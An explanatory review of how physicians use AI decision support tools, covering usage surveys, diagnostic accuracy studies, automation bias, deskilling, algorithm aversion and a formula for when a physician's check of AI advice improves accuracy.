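# Keeping Physicians Engaged with AI Decision Support: Alertness, Skill, Retraining and Professional Change

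## What does AI decision support do, and what is left for the physician?

AI decision support is software that gives a physician a finding, a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the physician. Some of it analyses scans or live video, some calculates risks from the patient's record, and a fast-growing part answers questions in ordinary prose. Usually, a physician checks the output and is responsible for what happens to the patient. This arrangement assumes that physicians can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and that they will still be able to after years of using the software. Engineers encountered the same assumptions decades ago when they automated chemical plants and cockpits, and much of the theory that medicine now borrows comes from them.

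### Three kinds of tool

Detection aids mark possible abnormalities in medical images. In a colonoscopy, for example, a physician steers a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection aid analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. The physician decides whether the box marks an adenoma, a fold or a bubble, and whether to remove any growth. The software does not steer the camera, so it cannot mark anything in a stretch of bowel that the camera never showed.

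Risk scores and alerts use data from the patient's record. A typical one is for sepsis, an uncontrolled reaction to infection that can kill quickly and looks unremarkable at first. The software recalculates a score as new pulse readings, temperatures and blood results arrive, and it pages a nurse or physician when the score crosses a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more patients but causes more false alarms. Simple reminders are an older form of these alerts. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports an example from Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, of a prompt to order a mammogram for women over 40. It also reports Poon's worry about tools that go further and diagnose difficult cases.

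Other decision support tools are assistants built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose, as ChatGPT does. The most important one in US medicine is OpenEvidence. A physician types a question, such as which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys, and gets a short answer with references to the medical literature. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found it strongest on questions that a guideline already answers and uneven on complex cases. OpenEvidence did not invent references, but it sometimes misinterpreted real ones. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that the company announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination, but that a pilot study from December 2025 found OpenEvidence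 answered only about a third of complex and subspecialty questions correctly.

Some of these tools are easier to check than others. When a tool draws a box on a video, the physician can look at what is inside it. With a risk score, the physician can see only the number and perhaps the readings behind it. To check a prose answer properly, the physician has to open the cited paper and see whether it supports the sentence, which takes longer than asking the question.

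### Who uses them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question on AI use, 72% named at least one use in their own practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who did not know which AI uses their practice offered. Much of the reported use is paperwork. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39% (13% in 2024), and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. All of these figures are self-reported, and physicians may well not count a model built into a scanner.

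*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that more than half of US physicians now use AI daily. Usage logs are better evidence than surveys. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in *JAMA* of about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, had asked OpenEvidence since January 2024. Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The June figure includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

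Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that a third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, while fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Many questions were outside the asker's own specialty, with the share ranging from 35% in one field to 88% in emergency medicine. Nearly every emergency patient has a disease that belongs to another specialty, so the 88% probably overstates how unfamiliar the subjects were to those physicians. The pattern still matters for checking answers, because physicians are asking most about the subjects where they are least equipped to judge the answer. A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), makes the same point and adds that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions, so the reliability of the treatment advice physicians actually seek is largely unknown. Physicians within ten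 years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

### How good the diagnoses are

AI systems now match or beat physicians on many written diagnostic tasks. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in *Science* in April 2026, is the best-known comparison. The researchers gave real emergency-department records from a Boston hospital to o1-preview, an OpenAI model, and to two attending physicians in internal medicine. Two other attendings graded the diagnoses without knowing whether the model or a physician had made them (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). In early emergency cases,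 the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50 to 55% for the physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*).

Smithsonian Magazine notes that the model worked only from written documentation. Someone had already looked at the patient, picked out what seemed to matter and typed it in. But o1-preview is a 2024 model, and its 67% result very likely understates how well late-2026 models would do with the same records.

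Models and physicians both did less well in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026), which used real emergency chest-pain cases and required the models to request information before seeing it. Four emergency physicians in China worked on the same validation set of 307 cases. They scored 33.6% on one diagnostic measure, below four of the models, and had the highest costs, which the researchers attributed to defensive medicine (ordering extra tests for protection). The ranking deserves little weight because only four physicians took part and the researchers had translated and adapted the cases for them.

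How the models failed is more useful to anyone who has to check one. In the heart-attack cases they got wrong, they had requested about one of the three available troponin results. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and emergency physicians check whether its level rises over several hours. The models gave one striking finding more weight than the history and the trend. Some failures persisted when the same model received the whole record at once, so requesting too little information was not the only problem. These results don't show how well a physician and an AI perform together, which has to be measured separately from how each performs alone.

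### Where the physician can step in

Suppose a 45-year-old woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the Boston researchers included a real lupus patient among their cases. The woman in this example could have a heart attack, a clot in the lung, or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that lupus can cause. The department has an LLM that reads her record and produces a ranked list of diagnoses.

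The physician might take the history, examine the patient and write down "probably pericarditis, rule out heart attack" before opening the model's list. This is called commit-first. Because the physician has already written down an assessment, they notice if the model's list differs. This takes a few extra minutes and duplicates some thinking.

The physician and the AI can also work at the same time. Suggestions appear on the screen while the patient is still describing the pain, and each one may influence the physician's next question. The colonoscopy aid always works this way, because its box appears on the same screen as the image of the bowel. The help comes when it can do the most good, but nobody can tell afterwards what the physician would have seen without it.

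If the physician comes in after the AI, the model has already read the triage note, listed "heart attack" first among the possible diagnoses and drafted the orders. The physician then signs the orders or overrides the AI, which means departing from its suggestion in any way. This is quick, but it means the physician starts with a suggested diagnosis and then considers whether it fits the patient.

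Finally, a department can involve the physician only when the software sends an alert. A risk model scores everyone in the waiting room and pages someone about the high scores. If this woman's score stays low, the model pages no one and no physician has any output to check. The hospital may then miss her even if excellent physicians review every alert.

### What checking takes

Suppose the model puts a heart attack at the top of its list, but the patient has pericarditis. To catch the error, the physician has to read the list critically instead of glancing at it and signing. That attention is useless unless the physician knows what lupus does to the heart, and how troponin behaves over several hours, well enough to form a view independently of the model.

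Physicians can check the software's advice much better when they know something the software does not. For example, a patient's chest pain may ease when she leans forward, which points towards pericarditis, but nobody has entered this into the software. When the physician and the software have exactly the same information, and the software is on average better at using it, it is hard to say what the physician's check adds.

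Physicians also need time to check the AI's advice and authority to override it. A hospital can formally grant that authority but effectively remove it by requiring a written justification every time a physician departs from an alert, or by scheduling patients so tightly that physicians only have time to agree.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why this job is hard, is about process plants and, in places, flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

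Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. People retrieve knowledge well when they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may therefore have become inexperienced. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of supervisors had run the plant by hand, so the automated systems were "riding on their skills", but the next generation would not have those skills.

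Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also asks operators to judge whether the system is working properly, even though it installed the system because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

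Some of Bainbridge's analysis fits hospitals only loosely. A physician who uses decision support is usually still busy treating the patient rather than watching a quiet panel, and can also examine the patient, so is better placed than Bainbridge's operator was. Other parts fit uncomfortably well. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a wrong diagnosis from an LLM reads as smoothly as a right one. She also observed that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working out what to do. Checking the advice adds work too. She described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to spend time checking the computer as well.

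Her argument contains two problems that people often confuse. One is alertness, or whether the physician is looking, and the other is expertise, or whether the physician could judge what is there. An endoscopist with twenty years' practice could identify a growth in the bowel, but may not be looking for one at the end of a long list, when the software has drawn no box on the screen for half an hour. A resident (a physician in specialist training) may read every line of an LLM's answer carefully and still be unable to tell that the dose is wrong. A rest break might help the endoscopist but not the resident, who needs teaching. Each problem can also make the other worse. For example, a physician who can no longer judge the output has little reason to look at it closely.

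### The vocabulary

Six terms name the ways in which reliance on AI goes wrong or right.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepting an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong | The software marks an X-ray as normal, and the physician skips the corner with the fracture |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment | After one bad false alarm, a physician ignores a sepsis score that beats unaided guesses |
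| Calibrated trust | Relying on the AI more where it is likely to be right and checking harder where it is likely to be wrong | A physician accepts a routine guideline answer but opens the sources for a rare drug combination |
| Deskilling | Losing a skill that one once had | An endoscopist who used to spot flat growths misses them when the software is off |
| Never-skilling | Failing to build a skill in training because AI did the task from the start | A resident who has always had a list of possible diagnoses from the AI cannot write one alone |
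| Mis-skilling | Learning an AI system's errors or biases as if they were sound practice | A trainee learns from a tool that misses rashes on dark skin, and goes on missing them |

Researchers use different terms for these problems. In their systematic review, *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues use "upskilling inhibition" for something close to never-skilling. They found that researchers disagree about whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. The 22 papers they reviewed were mostly interviews, conceptual pieces and opinion, so there is little measurement behind the terms. One of the few measurements since then, a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, raised concern about skill loss in experienced physicians. Yet in the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss in students and residents, compared with 28%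 about their own.

People disagree about when deskilling does harm. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that he can no longer read a map and does not mind. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled the fear that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Tanner reports Chehade as saying that the newer techniques improved until surgeons could use them to handle many of those complications. As long as hospitals rely on physicians to check the AI, somebody still needs the skills for that check, so this argument is fair only for skills that nobody needs any more.

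## Why do physicians accept wrong advice from AI?

A physician who agrees with a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake without it. Readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* agreed with the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms. But the scans that software misreads are often unclear, and people misread unclear scans too. To count the errors the AI caused, researchers need to know what the same or similar physicians would have decided without it.

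### Separating the AI's errors from the physician's own

The simplest way to measure how AI advice affects a judgment is to record the judgment before and after showing the AI's output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, wrong AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and correct feedback raised it by 13.4. This design records every change of judgment, but it can't show what happens when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, as it is in most products.

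Researchers can instead have physicians read the same cases twice, some weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. But a pathologist who looks at the same slide twice may give two different answers even without AI. Unless some participants do both rounds unaided, researchers can easily mistake this inconsistency for the AI's influence.

The clearest way to measure how often wrong AI advice misleads physicians is to run the AI for all of them but show its output to only some. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested diagnoses while the physician was still taking the history. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for physicians who couldn't see it. So roughly seven in ten of the shared errors would probably have happened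 anyway. The difference of 16.5 percentage points is the best estimate of the AI's effect, but it is uncertain. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

### A randomized trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of wrong advice from an LLM, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases). For every case, they could use or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could also consult ordinary reference sources.

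The researchers assigned the physicians at random to two groups of 22. They gave one group the model's six recommendations unaltered, but planted errors in three of them for the other group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the errors as subtle but meant to be identifiable by trained doctors. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) awarded participants points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

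Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on this score, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. These raw gaps are 11.6 and 14.4 points, but the researchers' main results are gaps of 14.0 and 18.3 points, adjusted using a statistical model that holds other influences on the score constant. The adjustment widened both gaps, which suggests that the group with flawed advice had a slight advantage in whatever the model held constant. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted top-diagnosis gap runs from 10.0 to 26.6 points, so it is much clearer that flawed advice lowered scores than by how much.

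These averages also include the three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points.

Physicians in the trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. They also had other sources and more than twelve minutes per case, so the result is harder to attribute to the set-up than in the many experiments that show participants the AI's answer whether or not they want it. Because consultation was voluntary, the trial measured the effect of *offering* flawed advice. About 30% of physicians did not consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average. People also tend to ask for help when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to notice that the help is wrong.

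The trial had no group working without AI, and this limits what it can say about cause. The control group got sound advice on all six cases, so part of the gap is help that the other group missed out on. The trial shows that bad advice produces worse answers than good advice, but not that these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues on 72 physicians with AI training.)

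The sample was small, and participants had no patients to examine. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a physician would see in practice. If the model were wrong in one case out of twenty, the average loss would be much smaller, though each error might be harder to catch because the physician would not expect it. Clinicians also accept wrong computer advice outside experiments, and did so long before LLMs. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 commentary, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were unnecessarily treated with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

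### Wrong prompts on mammograms

An earlier study found similar results among radiologists. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI system (RSNA describes the set-up). No real AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures again compare good advice with bad advice.

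*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the stronger study because it used a commercial product and an unaided baseline. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, an AI detection aid. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 healthy cases that it flagged.

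On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. But on the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, their median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's images on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three prompts on the images. The prompts had low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers.

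Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. The eye tracking supports this only weakly. On the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% is small compared with the drop in detection. Some readers may well have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

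The readers may also have simply become more reluctant to call women back, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, found that AI support cut sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28% across a whole test set. Taib and colleagues had no second unaided round that could rule out this explanation. A fall of 32 points seems too large to attribute to general caution, but a sample of ten readers and 14 missed cancers is too small to be sure.

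### The mechanisms

Anchoring is the pull of an answer that someone has already seen. When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI. The weight given to the AI's advice is 0 if the expert ignores it and 1 if they fully adopt it. For example, if an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did.

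Averaging one's own estimate with the AI's can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one. It does harm when the expert gives a wrong AI estimate as much weight as a right one. In about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, which matters for genetic testing of the tumour, moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Some of these experts might have crossed the cut-off without AI advice, a possibility that can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task unaided.

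Forming their own view first may not protect physicians much from wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, who shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct rating of their own in 33.9% when they saw it second. These results suggest that anchoring on the first answer is not the main problem, though the evidence is weak with so few readers.

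If physicians instead accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, they should accept more errors when an answer is harder to verify. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this pattern. Pesapane's group also found that heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both error rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists were reading the same cases for the third time, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found less benefit from explanations. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from its unaided baseline to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a statistically insignificant improvement (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

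An LLM makes checking feel less necessary because its answer arrives complete, with reasons and next steps. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment that comes close, with nearly 800 people and an AI dermatology tool. Fluent but wrong explanations cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Fluency may therefore mislead physicians most on subjects they know little about.

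Complacency develops over time. After hundreds of correct outputs, checking seems like wasted work, and physicians do less of it. They are therefore likely to accept a larger share of a better AI's errors, and long-standing users are likely to catch fewer errors than newcomers, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test either prediction. Taib's readers had little previous experience with AI, so years of reliance can't explain their missed cancers. People can also trust a product because of its reputation. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that many radiologists assumed the commercial software must have been tuned for high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

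Rare errors are hard to spot even for someone who does not trust the AI. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. He put the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would encounter one such miss in every 2,500 mammograms. In Taib's test set, the rate was 14 in 60. Experiments like Taib's probably overstate how often physicians receive wrong advice and understate how often they fail to catch it.

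Time pressure made people rely more on the AI in a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which put a time limit on half of the images. Experts did not switch from right to wrong more often under the limit, but when they did switch, their estimates were further off. Physicians can also accept wrong advice without time pressure, as those in Pakistan did even though they had plenty of time.

Finally, a physician may doubt the AI and go along with it anyway. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even when they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that such marks unsettle referring physicians, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to explain why. This deference should mostly affect false alarms, because dismissing a mark leaves a disagreement on record, while missing a cancer the AI didn't mark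 does not. It should also be weaker in experiments, where nobody can sue, and the readers in Taib's study did dismiss false alarms readily. Physicians can also defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague.

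### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians eventually learn what happened to some of their patients, and this feedback might expose a bad AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether it does in two experiments with 223 physicians in total, recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the AI's labels were meaningless.

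In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from many people because of a meaningless label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their ratings were 69.5 for the "high sensitivity" group and 51 for the other.

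The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but the physicians gave ratings of 67.6 and 47.2.

The physicians failed to learn from the evidence partly because of how they treated patients. They could see that a drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, and saw many of the rest recover. Because physicians acted on the label, they saw few of the untreated cases that would have shown it was wrong. This problem is worse in ordinary practice because physicians learn outcomes late or never.

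Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not measurably more influenced by it, and general attitudes to AI made no clear difference either. Physicians may have been responding to the label itself more than to the fact that it came from an AI. Members of the public behaved the same way in an earlier version of the task that did not present the classification as AI-based. The task was also very artificial. Physicians had no history or test results to compare with the label, and they were not told whether the AI had been validated, so many probably assumed that it had.

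### Novices and experts

Experience helps physicians resist wrong AI advice, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error. Kim and colleagues gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one spot that the AI had falsely marked as an aneurysm. Without the AI, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology rated 63% of these spots as certainly normal. With it, they rated 23% as certainly normal and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced neuroradiologists rated 63% as certainly normal both with and without the AI. The residents also gained the most from the software, finding every real aneurysm with it and 69% without it.

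Other studies found smaller differences in the same direction. In Milan, when readers saw a wrong rating first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, although each group had only two people. Students in the 2025 radiography experiment lost 9.6 points because of wrong feedback, twice the overall figure. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) could not reliably tell whether the AI's influence was helping or harming them.

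Taib's readers had more experience than most of these participants and still missed cancers they had found six weeks earlier. Experts can examine a false mark and reject it, as when someone who has seen thousands of brain scans recognises a harmless loop in a blood vessel. But nothing prompts them to look at a cancer the software has not marked, so they have to keep searching as if they had no software, and years of experience do not guarantee that they will.

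## When does a physician's check make the result better?

The value of a physician's check depends on how often physicians accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject right advice. Because a good AI is right far more often than it is wrong, rejecting even a small share of its right answers can cancel out the benefit of correcting a large share of its wrong ones.

### The condition

Suppose an AI answers one question about each patient, and a physician reviews every answer and keeps or changes it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the physician spoils. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the physician left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the physician fixed it:

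combined accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The AI alone scores *a*. The pair does better only if (1 − a)h is larger than af, which means that the physician fixes more answers than they spoil. Rearranged, the condition is:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a physician corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 patients, the AI makes 100 errors and the physician corrects 40 of them. If the physician also changes 3% of the AI's 900 correct answers to wrong ones, that adds 27 errors, and the pair is right 91.3% of the time. At 5%, it adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls to 89.5%, below the AI's own 90%. In this example, the physician's check improves accuracy only if the physician changes fewer than about 4.4% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

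The condition gets much harder to meet as the AI improves. At 98% accuracy, the share of errors the physician corrects must be more than 49 times the share of right answers the physician spoils. The AI now makes only 20 errors in 1,000 patients, so even a perfect reviewer could add only two percentage points. A physician who still catches 40% of the errors fixes eight, and can spoil at most seven of the 980 correct answers if the check is to improve the result.

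Telling physicians to be more sceptical of the AI doesn't necessarily help, because they then override more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Telling them to trust it makes them override fewer of both. The ratio of wrong to right answers overridden improves only if physicians get better at recognising which answers are wrong.

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI has the easier question of whether physicians do better with it than without it. Physicians using the AI can easily do better than unaided physicians and still do worse than the AI alone.

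### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors as equally bad. If the errors a physician fixes are on average ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the required ratio at 98% accuracy falls from 49 to 4.9. A physician who orders some unnecessary scans but catches a few heart attacks the AI missed may lower accuracy and still reduce total harm.

It also doesn't account for where *h* comes from, and *h* should be higher when the physician has examined the patient. Most experiments remove this advantage by giving the physician and the AI the same written case. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's. In this model, the overlap between their evidence and the AI's capability determine whether the worker improves the result, makes it worse or should leave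 the task to the AI.

Finally, the formula covers only cases that the AI has answered. It leaves out the benefit when a physician notices a patient who triggered no alert, or realises that someone asked the AI the wrong question.

### Right advice that physicians reject

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, published enough detail to apply the formula to real decisions. They had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer, with and without an AI. The AI was right in 880 of 1,034 decisions, or 85.1%. The endoscopists corrected 35.7% of its errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 18.8% of the cases where it was right. The ratio of those two rates is 1.9, and it had to exceed 5.7 for their checks to improve on the AI's answers. Using the AI raised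 their accuracy from 68.7% to 74.5%, but they would have reached 85.1% by copying its answers.

In 154 of these 165 spoiled answers, the endoscopist also got the same video wrong without the AI, so the AI's correct answer had failed to persuade them. When asked later why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often could say only that it "did not feel right". Some of this hesitation may have been reasonable, because the AI's marks sometimes flickered on and off. The researchers suggest that experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI, but they base this on 11 decisions. When the AI was right, experts and non-experts both ended up wrong in 19% of cases.

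This is algorithm aversion, and it isn't limited to endoscopy. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of studies on the topic find it, most strongly among highly trained experts. In two experiments reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a person, and in one, they also agreed less with the AI's advice on difficult cases.

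The best-known medical example is a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, reports that the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard accuracy measure, but that giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on AI recommendations, describes two mistakes behind this result. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same image.

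Physicians' aversion to AI advice may fade in ordinary practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US health system who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They disagreed with 2 to 3% of its negative results throughout. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from agreement rates. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all, so they can't all have been checking the AI equally well.

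These results are consistent with the evidence on automation bias. Roser's endoscopists also switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 decisions. A physician can trust the AI too much in one case and too little in the next, and both mistakes lower the ratio.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The trial that drew most attention to this problem was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through up to six vignettes in an hour, using either GPT-4 and ordinary reference sources or the reference sources alone. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

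It is tempting to conclude that the physicians threw away 16 points by ignoring good advice, but the trial didn't measure that. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so they may have received worse answers. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, nobody tested the proposed explanations. The score for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through the six cases. (A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, took this result as its starting point and tested a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration.)

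The same group then tested treatment and follow-up decisions, and the physicians did better. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions on five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points, but those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the physicians neither improved nor worsened its performance.

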